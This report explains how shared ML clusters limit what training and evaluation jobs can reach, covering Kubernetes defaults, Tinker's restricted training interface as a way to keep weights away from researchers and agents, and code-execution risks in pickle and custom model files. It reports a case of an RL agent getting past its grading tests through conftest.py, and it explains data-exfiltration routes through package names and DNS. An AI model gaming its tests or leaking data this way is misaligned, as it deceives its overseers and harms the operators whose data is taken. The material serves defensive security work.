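# Limiting what machine learning training and evaluation jobs can access on shared clusters

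## What a training or evaluation job needs, and where its access can be limited

Machine learning clusters are groups of networked computers that many people share to train and test models. Users submit *jobs*, each consisting of a program and a request for machines, storage and network access. The same cluster often holds things that most users have no reason to read or change, such as private data, keys to other systems, and the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy of the model). A job's program can be almost any code. It may be written by a researcher, an outside company or a language model, and it usually imports a lot of other code that its author hasn't read. A job's *reach* is everything it can read, change or contact, directly or through a service it can use. Limiting a job's access means setting up the cluster so that its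 reach includes only what it needs to do its work.

Operators share clusters because the hardware is expensive and would otherwise sit idle for part of the day. *DeepShare* (2026), a paper on scheduling, reports that shared clusters have become the main platform for deep learning research and that operators commonly divide them into virtual clusters with a fixed quota for each group. Under fixed quotas, any capacity a group doesn't use sits idle, and many jobs don't fill even one modern chip, so a growing number of schedulers place several jobs on the same chip. Each increase in sharing saves money but puts one user's code closer to another's.

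### The parts of a cluster

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI data centre's computing environment into four zones. Users and outside data enter through the access zone. Software in the management zone administers the other zones, training runs in the computing zone, and the storage zone holds the data and models.

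Each machine in the computing zone is a *node*. It has ordinary processors and accelerators, most often GPUs (graphics processing units), which do the arithmetic of training in parallel. Large models need many GPUs at once, so fast links join the GPUs inside a node and a separate high-speed network joins the nodes. Much of the storage is in object stores, which support only two basic operations, PUT and GET.

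A *scheduler* decides which jobs run, where, and with what resources. Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, is common on AI clusters. Kubernetes, originally used for web services, is becoming more common. Its control plane accepts requests and assigns work to worker nodes in units called *pods*, each made of one or more containers.

A *container* is a group of processes with its own view of files and network. Its processes use the same *kernel* as everything else on the node. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices, so a flaw in it can let a process escape from its container into the host. For this reason, the Kubernetes documentation page *Multi-tenancy* rates containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines, which have their own kernels. A *microVM* is a small virtual machine that holds a single workload.

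The last part is credentials, the tokens or keys that a program uses to prove to a service who it is acting for. Anyone who steals a credential can use it just as well.

### A fine-tuning job, step by step

Suppose a company has an in-house language model with 8 billion parameters, and a researcher there wants it to answer questions about the company's billing software. She plans to *fine-tune* the model on 50,000 sample conversations, which means continuing its training on this smaller, specialised set. Her job uses two nodes with eight GPUs each.

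1. She submits a specification. It names a container image (a packaged file system with Python, the training library and her code), a command to run, 16 GPUs, and the storage to attach. For this she needs a credential of her own with permission to create jobs.
2. The control plane checks the specification against her group's quota, and the scheduler picks two nodes. None of her code has run yet.
3. Each node fetches the image from a registry. The node needs a credential for the registry; the program inside the container doesn't.
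4. The container starts, and her script installs two more Python packages. It needs a route to a package server.
5. The script loads the base model and the conversations. It needs to read one file set of about 16 gigabytes (two bytes per parameter) and one dataset.
6. Training begins. The script needs the GPUs, their driver, and the fast network to its other node, because at every step the 16 GPUs have to combine their gradients, the computed adjustments to the weights.
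7. Progress figures go to a tracking server, which the job must be able to write to.
8. Every half hour, and again at the end, the script writes a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, to one directory. At the largest sites hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, as Guo and Tomlinson note, so a job that can't save its work may never finish.

The job reads the base model and the conversations, writes figures and checkpoints, and contacts the package server, the services that store its files, and the other half of the job. It doesn't need access to the open internet, other people's jobs, the host's files, or the control plane once the job has started.

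### What the same job could also reach

Default settings usually give a job much more network access than it needs. On a Kubernetes cluster, every pod can open unencrypted connections to every other pod and look up the names of other groups' services. Outbound connections are also open by default, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, so the job could contact a colleague's database or any address on the internet. An operator can restrict this with a network policy, a rule about which connections a pod may make. If the cluster's network plugin doesn't support these policies, the cluster accepts them but doesn't enforce them. Even a strict policy doesn't block traffic between a pod and the node it runs on.

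Kubernetes also gives every pod a token for an account in its *namespace*, the subdivision of the cluster that the pod belongs to, unless someone turns this off. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, the default account can do little more than find out what kinds of request the control plane supports. But if a colleague gives that account permission to read stored passwords, perhaps to get one job working, every pod in the namespace that uses the account gets the same permission.

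On research clusters that run Slurm, jobs may be able to access the host itself. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes one such cluster, where containers are optional for jobs started from the command line, and jobs submitted without a container image run directly on the host. The designers accept this because they consider the cluster "semi-trusted", and they offer virtual machines to people who need stronger isolation. That seems reasonable for humanities scholars with known accounts. It would be a strange choice for a cluster that stores the weights of an unreleased model, because a job that runs as its user can normally open every file the user can open, including keys left in a home directory.

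Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the operator's software doesn't clear a GPU's memory between jobs, the next user may find remnants of someone else's data there.

### Whose code is running

How much of this access matters depends on who wrote the code, and the programs on a training cluster come from three different kinds of author.

The operator's code includes the scheduler, the drivers, the storage service and the software on each node. It has broad access because its work requires it. Comparatively few people write this code, and it changes slowly enough for someone to review the changes.

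The researcher's training code changes daily and imports hundreds of thousands of lines from elsewhere. It usually needs GPUs and weights. A program that computes gradients for a model in its own memory has to hold the weights there, and it can copy whatever it holds. Limits on reading can't withhold the weights from such a program, so a limit has to restrict where it can send copies.

Models write some of the code that these jobs run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. During each attempt, called a *rollout*, the model often issues commands for a computer to execute. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Amazon for programming tasks. An agent worker, which is ordinary software outside the model's control, receives a task and obtains a *sandbox*, an environment that confines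 running code to specified files, resources and network addresses. The model proposes a command, the worker sends it to the sandbox, and the output goes back to the model. When the model stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a second sandbox, runs tests there and uses the results as the reward.

The weights never enter either sandbox. They stay on the GPU machines that run the model, and only commands and their output pass between those machines and the sandboxes. Model-written code can therefore run on nodes without GPUs. Amazon runs it this way, in pods that have no token for the control plane. Yan and colleagues treat the trainer, the graders and the control plane as trusted, but not the model's code.

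This separation is easy to lose by accident. Suppose the researcher with the billing model adds an evaluation that runs short database programs written by the fine-tuned model and checks their answers. The quickest way to write it is to have her own script execute the programs. Programs that need only a small test database would then run alongside 16 gigabytes of weights, with her storage permissions and the ability to edit the scores.

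Some model-written code needs GPUs and weights because the model's task is machine learning research. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes an agent that makes training jobs run faster, and its sandbox contains the model's checkpoint and data, which the agent can't change. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system in which agents work in isolated pods and request separate GPU pods for their experiments. Systems like these make it harder to separate the researcher's code from the model's, and they are a large part of why access limits can't simply deny GPUs and weights to model-written code.

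### Where a limit can go

An operator can limit a job at three points: the operations the cluster offers, the specification the user submits, and the process once it runs.

Limiting the operations means giving users a *restricted interface*, a fixed set of requests that the operator's own code carries out. The billing researcher would keep her script on her own machine and send requests such as "compute gradients on these conversations" and "save the weights". Her code never runs on the cluster, so the operator doesn't have to confine it, but she can't do anything the operator didn't foresee. Object storage has a small, familiar interface of this kind. A job can fetch a file with GET or replace one with PUT, but it can't make the storage server run a program.

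*Admission control* checks a job's specification and accepts, alters or rejects the job before the scheduler places it. NVIDIA's *Security Restrictions and Cluster Limitations* lists the features blocked this way on its rented clusters, DGX Cloud Create. They include privileged containers, which have nearly the powers of the host's administrator; direct use of the host's files or network; and access to the socket that controls the container software, through which a process could start other containers of any kind. A *broker*, a proxy that submits jobs for a user, can do similar checks from outside the cluster and reject jobs that exceed the user's permissions. In *ATTUNE*, the agent can reach the cluster only through a broker.

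Admission control checks only a job's declared specification. It can establish that the billing job requests 16 GPUs, a known image and one output directory, but it cannot determine what the script will do with the weights after loading them.

The remaining limits apply to the process itself: the container or virtual machine around it, the permissions on its files, and the rules on its network. They apply whatever the code does, so they suit code that must stay general. But they also depend on the earlier checks. For example, a pod that uses the host's network shares the node's address. According to the Kubernetes documentation, most network plugins then can't distinguish the pod's traffic from the node's own and don't apply the network policy to it. With those plugins, users who are allowed to request host networking can bypass the policy.

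Limits like these hinder even honest users. DGX Cloud Create restricts Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's tool for finding out why a program is slow, because the tool needs a system permission that the service doesn't grant.

### Reach through a permitted service

The usual principle for setting limits is *least privilege*, which means giving each user and program only the access its work requires. For the billing job, the eight steps above roughly specify that access. The principle is usually written as an *allowlist*, which names what is permitted and refuses everything else. Kubernetes network policies become allowlists once they apply to a pod. They have no "deny" rules, and if several policies cover the same pod, it gets the union of what they allow. A colleague's permissive rule therefore overrides a strict one without any conflict or warning.

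Suppose the operator now gives the billing job an allowlist for *egress*, the traffic that leaves a sandbox or cluster. The job may contact storage, the tracking server, its other node and the package server. It has no route to the internet, but the package server does, because it queries a public index when someone requests a package it doesn't hold.

The script requests a package with a 60-character name that it has made up. The server doesn't have the package, so it passes the name on to the public index, outside the company. If each character can be any of 36 letters and digits, the name can carry about 310 bits, or 39 bytes, which is enough for most passwords. If the name encodes a password, anyone who runs the index or can read its logs can recover it. Sending the full 16-gigabyte checkpoint this way would take more than 400 million requests, or about seven weeks at a hundred a second,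 and someone should notice in that time. Downloads have no such size limit, and the job can fetch and run anything published on the index.

This is *transitive access*, access gained through a permitted service that can reach things the job can't reach directly. Every connection in the example obeyed the allowlist. DNS, the service that turns names into addresses, raises the same problem. A policy that denies all egress also blocks DNS, so Kubernetes recommends adding a rule that lets pods query the DNS server. If that server resolves outside names, lookups under an attacker's domain will reach the attacker's machine without anyone having to read logs.

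To find out what a job can reach, an operator therefore has to check what each service the job can connect to will do for it. A package server that holds only a fixed set of packages and forwards no requests closes the route in the example, but researchers then have to wait whenever they need a new package.

An agent can gain transitive access to data through a job as well as through a server. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle*, agents launch training jobs that read production data over read-only paths, while the system keeps members' data out of what the agents themselves see. An agent that writes a job and reads its output could still have the job print a record, depending on what the job may return.

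The *trusted computing base* of a limit is everything that has to work correctly for the limit to hold. For the egress rule, this means the node's kernel, the network plugin, the control plane that stores the rule, and the package server, which an operator might easily forget to list.

### Carelessness, malice, dependencies and models

An access limit that protects well against one kind of problem may do nothing against another, so it helps to consider each source of problems separately.

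A careless user is the mildest case and very likely the most common. Yan and colleagues describe an evaluation that created sandboxes without pacing its requests, which disrupted the admission of their own jobs and other people's. Quotas and sensible defaults handle most such problems, because a careless user isn't trying to get around them.

A malicious user has a valid account, can read the documentation, and can try one specification after another until something gets through, so access limits are only as strong as the weakest permitted route. Guo and Tomlinson list theft and sabotage among the things insiders may attempt, and observe that data can leave a shared cluster very fast. Who counts as the insider also depends on which party is seeking protection. They describe a three-way "trust dilemma" on shared hardware: users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights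 safe, and the operator wants protection from the code that users bring. A limit that only the operator enforces does little to protect a model owner who distrusts the operator.

A compromised dependency can run malicious code in an honest researcher's job. In December 2022, attackers targeted the training library PyTorch through a malicious dependency named torchtriton. Code that enters this way, at step 4 of the billing job, has the same access as the researcher's script, including access to weights and tokens. Vetting the researcher doesn't help, but egress limits can help a lot, because the attacker normally needs a way to send stolen material out and may know nothing about the particular cluster where the package runs.

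The remaining case is a model that looks for unintended routes to its goal. Guo and Tomlinson already count autonomous agents among the insiders. The model needn't intend harm or anything else, since training rewards whatever scores well and repeated attempts can find a shortcut by chance. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a shortcut, a run of 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of finding it at least once, and the reward then makes it more frequent. An agent at Amazon got around the tests that were supposed to grade it by using `conftest.py`, a file that Python's usual testing tool loads before it runs any tests. No network rule would have stopped this, since the agent's job was to edit files in that repository. Yan and colleagues dealt with it where the work leaves the sandbox. The trainer now drops test-configuration files from the patch and restores the official tests before grading.

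## Tinker: training through a small set of remote operations

Tinker, a commercial service that the AI company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, provides the restricted interface imagined for the billing researcher, in which she keeps her script and sends only requests. A user writes an ordinary Python loop and runs it on her own machine, which needs no GPU. The loop contains her data, her evaluations and her *loss function*, the formula for the number that training tries to lower. Four remote operations handle most of the remaining work: `forward_backward` computes gradients, `optim_step` uses them to change the model, `sample` generates text, and `save_state` stores a checkpoint. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service offers open-weight models with 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters.

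Thinking Machines built Tinker for convenience. It spreads a large model across many GPUs and recovers when one fails, while the user controls the algorithm. Anyone can download the base models elsewhere, so Tinker has no secret base weights to protect from its users. A week after the launch, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research inferred from Tinker's design, in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, that the same design could keep researchers away from secret weights.

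### One training step, call by call

Suppose the billing researcher moves her job to Tinker, with the public model Qwen3-8B in place of her company's own. She first asks for a training client. Her request contains the model's name and a few settings, and every later call goes through the client she gets back. Her script then converts the conversations into *tokens*, words or fragments of words that the model handles as integers. After that, each step needs only a few exchanges:

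| Call | What leaves her machine | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | the input tokens, the token that should come next at each position, a weight for each position, and the name of a loss | the log-probability of each target token, and the total loss |
| `optim_step` | the learning rate and a few similar settings | confirmation |
| `save_state` | a name for the checkpoint | the checkpoint's path on the service |
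| `sample` | a prompt, a maximum length and sampling settings | generated tokens, with log-probabilities |

A *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token. It is 0 for a token the model is certain of and about −4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. The standard loss for learning from examples is *cross-entropy*, which Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* defines as

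L = −Σ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the log-probability of the i-th target token and wᵢ is its weight. The researcher sets the weight to 1 on the support agent's answers and 0 on the customers' questions, so the model learns to write only the answers.

The service accumulates the gradients on its own GPUs until `optim_step` applies them. The documentation is slightly inconsistent on whether it also returns them to the user. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* mentions gradients in summarizing what `forward_backward` returns, but the output tensors listed for cross-entropy contain only log-probabilities.

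Little data crosses the boundary. If a step covers 128 conversations of 500 tokens each, and each number takes four bytes, she sends about 770 kilobytes and receives about 260. One pass over all 50,000 conversations transfers about 400 megabytes, while the model's 16 gigabytes of weights stay where they are.

In reinforcement learning the loop starts with `sample`. The service returns several answers to each prompt, along with the log-probability qᵢ that each token had when the model wrote it. The researcher's machine scores the answers and converts the scores into *advantages* Aᵢ, which are positive for tokens to encourage and negative for tokens to discourage. She sends all of this back with `forward_backward` and names a loss called `importance_sampling`:

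L = −Σ exp(pᵢ − qᵢ) Aᵢ

The exponential is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. It corrects for differences between the model that generated the answers and the model being trained.

A Tinker user doesn't send her scoring program to the service. If a task requires the model to run commands, she runs those on her own machine too, so she needs a sandbox for them and Thinking Machines doesn't. Without one, a command the model writes could read her Tinker key and use it to train, sample and load her checkpoints.

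### Low-rank adapters and a shared base model

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every entry. Tinker uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W is n × n, then B is n × r and A is r × n, where r is the *rank*, 32 by default on Tinker. With n = 4,096 and r = 32, W has 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many. Training changes only B and A, and the full set of these matrices for a model is called its *adapter*.

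An adapter can't learn as much as a full model, but Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning and for supervised training on small to medium datasets. Training becomes less efficient when a dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. Large batches also sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, at any rank. As a very rough rule, the company suggests using at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens the model must learn to write. If the billing answers average 300 tokens each, they total 15 million. A rank-32 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has tens of millions of parameters, so her job should fit.

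Because W never changes, many users can train against one copy of it. According to Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood*, the service assigns each training run to a pool of machines that work in lockstep. In each cycle, the pool computes gradients and updates for several adapters, often from different users, so the GPUs stay busy while any one user's script prepares its next batch.

The drawback is delay. A small batch takes as long per step as a large one. A script that waits for the result of `forward_backward` before requesting `optim_step` misses a cycle and uses three cycles per step. Submitting both requests at once reduces this to one.

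Tinker users can share resources more closely than two jobs on one GPU, because their tokens can pass through the same training run with no container separating them. The service's software has to apply each gradient to the right adapter and return each result to the right user, so all of that software is part of the trusted computing base. But it receives requests of a known form instead of arbitrary programs, which should make it much easier to defend.

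### Custom losses without custom code

The loss is one of the things researchers change most, so allowing only a fixed set of losses would rule out a lot of research. Tinker uses the chain rule to avoid this restriction.

Let L be any differentiable loss that depends on the model only through the log-probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its gradient with respect to the model's trainable parameters is then

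∇L = Σ gᵢ ∇pᵢ, where gᵢ = ∂L/∂pᵢ

Computing the ∇pᵢ requires the model, but the coefficients gᵢ depend only on the formula for L and the current values of the pᵢ. The service can therefore send the log-probabilities to the user, who computes the coefficients locally and sends them back as plain numbers. The service treats these as constants and computes the gradient of Σ gᵢ pᵢ, which equals ∇L. It needs no new code for this, because Σ gᵢ pᵢ is cross-entropy with the weights wᵢ = −gᵢ. Tinkex, an unofficial client for the Elixir programming language, sends −gᵢ as the weights in its requests.

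Here is an example with two tokens. At one position in a reply, the researcher wants the model to prefer "refund" to "invoice", and she doesn't care about any other word. The model currently gives "refund" a probability of 0.2 and "invoice" 0.4. Her loss is the negative logarithm of the share that "refund" has of the two:

L = −ln[exp(p₁) / (exp(p₁) + exp(p₂))] = −ln(0.2 / 0.6) ≈ 1.10

Differentiating gives

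g₁ = 0.2/0.6 − 1 = −2/3

g₂ = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3

So she sends the weights 2/3 for "refund" and −2/3 for "invoice". To check this, suppose the model has a single parameter, and increasing it raises p₁ at a rate of 0.5 and lowers p₂ at a rate of 0.1. The true gradient of her loss is (−2/3)(0.5) + (2/3)(−0.1) = −0.4. Without the loss formula, the service uses the two weights to compute −[(2/3)(0.5) + (−2/3)(−0.1)], which is also −0.4. The gradients match only at the current parameters, so she has to recompute the two weights at every step.

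Tinker's `forward_backward_custom` does this automatically. The client prepares the data, and the server runs the model forward and returns the log-probabilities. The client then evaluates and differentiates the user's function, and the server runs an ordinary `forward_backward` with the resulting weights. The function may compare several sequences, as losses for learning from human preferences do. It can also use private data, because only target tokens and weights go to the server, while other fields attached to an example stay on the client.

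According to Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions*, a call with a custom loss uses 1.5 times the arithmetic of a normal call and takes up to three times as long. The first figure makes sense for LoRA. With W frozen, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so one extra forward pass raises the total from two units to three. The extra waiting time comes from how the service schedules the operations.

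Thinking Machines is now adding a faster route that gives up part of this separation. Version 0.39.0 of the client, which Thinking Machines' *Tinker Python SDK* (2026) dates to 7 November 2026, includes an early version of `create_custom_loss`. According to Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient*, the client traces the user's function into a graph of mathematical operations and, where the server supports this, uploads the graph to run there, which removes the extra pass. The function may use only Python's `math` module and the PyTorch library, and it may not branch on computed values, use PyTorch's neural-network modules or capture outside tensors.

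The graph is far more restricted than arbitrary Python, but it is still a small program that the user supplies, and it runs next to the weights. The client library performs the check described here, and a malicious user could bypass it by writing her own client. The restriction is therefore a security limit only if the server also checks the graph.

### What the interface can't express

Researchers can build most common training methods from these operations, including supervised learning, learning from preferences and several forms of reinforcement learning. Several other kinds of work don't fit:

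- New architectures. The user names a base model from a list. She can choose the adapter's rank and whether to train the attention layers, the MLP layers (the blocks between them) and the output layer, but she can't add a layer or change how one works.
- Losses on internal activations, the intermediate values inside the network. A custom loss receives log-probabilities and nothing else from the model. `forward_backward_custom` has an option that once specified the type of input, but "logprobs" is its only permitted value, and Thinking Machines plans to remove it.
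- New GPU kernels. A kernel in this sense is a small program that runs on the GPU, unrelated to an operating system's kernel. No documented call uploads one.
- Other optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. For a year this meant AdamW, the usual choice. Thinking Machines' *What’s new* announces a second one, the company's own Dimuon, which a user must select when she creates the client. She can change the learning rate between steps but can't supply a rule of her own.
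- Training all of a model's weights. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation*, from November 2025, listed full fine-tuning among the features the company expected to add. The current overview still offers only LoRA.

Some of these gaps come from what Thinking Machines chose to build. The design allows full-weight training, as Redwood Research points out, although users could then no longer share one base model. The activations gap is harder to close. An operation that returned activations would expose the model's internals, and one that applied a user's function to them would have to run that function beside the weights. Work that uses activations therefore generally has to run as a program with access to the model.

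Tinker's set of built-in losses has also grown, from three in November 2025 to seven now, one of them still experimental. Thinking Machines invites users to propose custom losses that should be built in. This is a reasonable way to run such an interface, because the operator reviews each addition once and every user can then call it. But an operator relying on the interface for security would have to judge what each new option could reveal as well as whether it's useful.

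### What it still gives away

A user who can't read the weights can still learn a lot about the model, most obviously from its samples. She can collect answers to many prompts and train another model to imitate them, and nothing in the interface distinguishes this from ordinary use.

Log-probabilities carry more information than text does. Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient* documents calls that return the most likely tokens at each position, or the log-probabilities of any tokens the user picks. The server limits each request, but a user can combine many requests to get the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. A language model's last layer typically turns an internal vector of a few thousand numbers into scores for 100,000 or more tokens. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only a few thousand independent directions. Someone who collects enough complete lists can count these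 directions and learn the vector's length, called the model's width, which is part of its architecture. An open-weight model's width is already public. A company with a secret architecture would want to return fewer log-probabilities, but custom losses depend on them.

The checkpoint archive that a user downloads contains the adapter's weights and configuration, according to Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights*. An adapter is of little use without the base model. But if an operator exported the merged matrix W′, anyone who also had B and A could subtract their product and recover W. A service that keeps its base model secret must therefore never export merged weights. Even adapters alone reveal some information about the base model, because each update to B and A depends on activations inside it.

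Checkpoints can also pass between users. Tinker has access tokens that let one account load or copy weights that belong to another.

Finally, running a custom loss on the user's machine keeps her code off the cluster but makes it harder for a reviewer to tell what she is training the model to do. Although the server can read all of her tokens, it receives only a list of weights for the loss, with no explanation of why she chose them.

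### How far the design could replace access to weights

Redwood Research guesses that about 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading AI developers now do so with scripts on machines that can read the weights. Such a script can save a copy of the weights, run the model without any record, or fine-tune it in private. Redwood argues that an internal service like Tinker would keep the weights and architecture on its servers and let the company log every sample. It makes the same case for AI agents that do research, since an agent with a shell on a GPU machine has the same opportunities as a person.

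A researcher could still attack the servers, which Redwood considers much easier to defend than weights that researchers can load. She could also use the permitted operations to train the model towards harmful behaviour with data that looks harmless. In late 2025 Redwood thought it unclear whether anyone could prevent or detect this.

The argument is weaker on how much research could move to such an interface. Redwood expects it to cover most work on reinforcement learning algorithms, on new training tasks, and on how training affects a model's personality. Research on pre-training, optimisers and performance would still need direct access, but small models or early checkpoints would usually be enough. The work that needs the dangerous weights themselves would then be mainly the study of a model's internals, and perhaps of *quantisation*, which stores weights with fewer bits and may need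 testing on the final model. Redwood concludes that a majority of research at these companies could do without access to dangerous weights. The list seems sensible, but it's one informed observer's estimate, and the post includes no count of actual projects.

The idea can be useful even if the estimate is inexact. If one researcher in ten still needed the weights, a company could watch that researcher much more closely. Speed may be the greater obstacle. Redwood worried that the extra network trips would make such a service less efficient than a direct script, and the extra time that custom losses take partly supports this. Tinker recovers the speed by letting users upload the loss, but this puts a little user code back on the server.

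### The same operations elsewhere

Other companies now offer nearly the same calls. Fireworks AI's *custom train step* uses `forward_backward_custom` with Tinker's settings object for the optimiser, and Baseten has `forward_backward`, `optim_step` and `save_state` in a service named Loops. Together AI, a cloud company, has a training server called xorl with the same core operations, plus several that exist only for compatibility with Tinker's client. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* also includes full-weight training, so the limit to adapters isn't inherent in the interface. This much imitation is good evidence that researchers can get real work done with these calls, but it is little evidence about security, because none of these companies needed the design to be secure to find it useful.

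xorl in fact shows how easily one more operation could undo the restriction. Together AI's *API Reference* lists a call that registers an inference server and another that broadcasts the model's current weights to every registered server. For an operator who runs both training and inference, this is a practical way to keep them in step. But the server offers these calls at the same network address as `forward_backward`. If an operator let ordinary users make them, a user could register a machine of her own and have the service send her the weights.

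## Model files and research code that must run as programs

Tinker's fixed operations don't support research on new architectures or on a model's activations, so this work has to run as a program on machines that hold weights. Even loading a model in such a program can execute code that the researcher has never read. Suppose the billing researcher wants to compare her company's model with a public one. She downloads the public model from Hugging Face, the largest *model hub* (a site where people publish trained models), and loads it in her usual job on the cluster. Any code that runs during loading can access everything her script can, including the company's weights, the customer conversations and her tokens.

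### Why a pickle file is a program

PyTorch saves models by default with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Pickle can store almost any Python object because the file contains instructions for rebuilding it. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the small virtual machine that carries out these instructions. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the newest item first. To rebuild a tensor (an array of numbers), it works roughly as follows:

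1. An import instruction contains the name of a function, such as one that builds a tensor from raw bytes. The machine imports the function and puts it on the stack.
2. Further instructions add the function's arguments, such as the tensor's shape and the location of its bytes.
3. A call instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function, and puts the result back.
4. A stop instruction ends the process, and Python receives whatever is on top of the stack.

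The format doesn't restrict which functions a file can call. A file can call a Python standard library function that runs any shell command as easily as it calls the function that builds tensors. Legitimate libraries also rely on this lack of restriction, because it lets the author of a new class decide how Python should rebuild its objects.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later sample excludes older repositories, so the two figures don't measure a decline.

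Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The loader copies the bytes into arrays, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. The loader must still check the header. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 tensor of two-byte numbers should take exactly 33,554,432 bytes, all of them inside the file. These checks are short and the same for every model, which makes the loader much easier to audit than a pickle file.

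### Code published beside the weights

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code for using them. For a common architecture, Hugging Face's Transformers library already contains the necessary code, and a short configuration file selects it. For a new architecture, the model's author publishes Python files in the same repository as the weights. Transformers runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. PyTorch Hub, another source of models, has a similar option called `trust_repo`.

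These flags allow any Python code, not just layer definitions, to run with all the privileges of the user's process. Storing the weights in safetensors doesn't limit what this code can do.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counts repositories with such code on five platforms. It includes those with a custom-code tag or with files whose names the loading libraries look for, such as `hubconf.py` or any Python file whose name begins with `modeling_`. For OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, it includes every repository.

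| Platform | Repositories with custom code | All repositories (rounded) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | all |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | all |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 69,000 | 4.6% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 193,000 | 3.2% |
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2.1 million | 1.7% |

The counts add up to 46,097, though the study reports around 45,000. Siddiq and colleagues then traced which functions could run during loading, which reduced the Python files to examine from 128,487 to 67,009. They examined these with three static analysers, which inspect code without running it, and with YARA, which searches for known patterns, including those of malware.

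Semgrep, a code analyser, found the most serious weaknesses. It flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Most of its classified findings there involved unsafe deserialization, such as loading further pickle files, followed by uses of `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code. On PyTorch Hub, it flagged 10 of the 26 repositories.

Many of the other alerts are weak evidence of a security problem. Bandit, another analyser, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its alerts there were about `assert` statements, an ordinary way to stop a program when a condition fails. More than 98% of the alerts from the third tool, CodeQL, came from one rule about leaking secrets through timing. About 83% of the YARA matches on Hugging Face were for a 3D graphics file format, and Siddiq and colleagues don't treat these matches as clear evidence of malware.

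The total is also inexact. It includes any repository that had a file with the right name, even if the model can be loaded without that file. It probably also counts some models twice, because OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from elsewhere in bulk. On the other hand, static analysis can miss code that a Python program imports or generates while it runs, so the total may leave some repositories out. The study is good evidence that custom code is a normal part of sharing models, but it doesn't establish how many of these repositories are dangerous.

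Privileges matter more than alert rates to a cluster operator, because a repository with no alerts gets the same access as one with fifty. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning, and none isolated custom code during loading. Siddiq and colleagues also tried four scanners built mainly for model files, which found nothing in the Python code that runs on loading. Users can also misunderstand what they are permitting. Among more than 600 developer discussions, a recurring mistake was to think that the flag only lets the library read metadata.

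A careful user can read the Python files and then *pin* the revision, so that she always downloads that exact version. Anyone who later hijacks the author's account can't change the user's copy, but she has to read the code carefully enough the first time to catch anything malicious.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

A loader can read existing pickle files while blocking most of what the format allows. PyTorch's `weights_only` option does this. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* says the restricted loader can't import anything while it reads a file and calls only functions and classes on an allowlist. Comments in PyTorch's source code list some of the permitted constructors, including `Parameter`, which holds trainable weights, and the dictionary type `OrderedDict`. These and a few others are enough to rebuild a *state dict*, a dictionary that maps the name of each set of weights to a tensor.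 Users can add functions they trust to the allowlist.

PyTorch added the option in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, mikaylagawarecki illustrated the need for the new default with an incident at ByteDance, where an intern reportedly attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting malicious code into model checkpoints. The checkpoints were the company's own files, so a rule covering only downloads from public hubs wouldn't have helped.

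Under the new default, state dicts of plain tensors still load, but whole model objects don't, and stored NumPy arrays need extra permission. Kellas and colleagues found that this restricted loader would reject at least one model in 219 (15.4%) of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. Many of the blocked functions came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

Some users and libraries respond by turning off the restricted mode. The text-processing library flair disables it inside its loading function, so people who use flair get the unrestricted loader without choosing it. PyTorch's error message also includes instructions for disabling the mode, with a warning to do so only for trusted files.

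In April 2025, a flaw in PyTorch's restricted mode became public. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that in version 2.5.1 and earlier a model file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. The flaw is a case of deserialization of untrusted data, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6.0, which made the mode the default, also fixed the flaw. The accompanying advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had treated the mode as safe, so the flaw exposed people who had followed the advice.

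A second flaw became public in January 2026. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), versions before 2.10.0 let a crafted checkpoint corrupt memory in the restricted loader and possibly run code.

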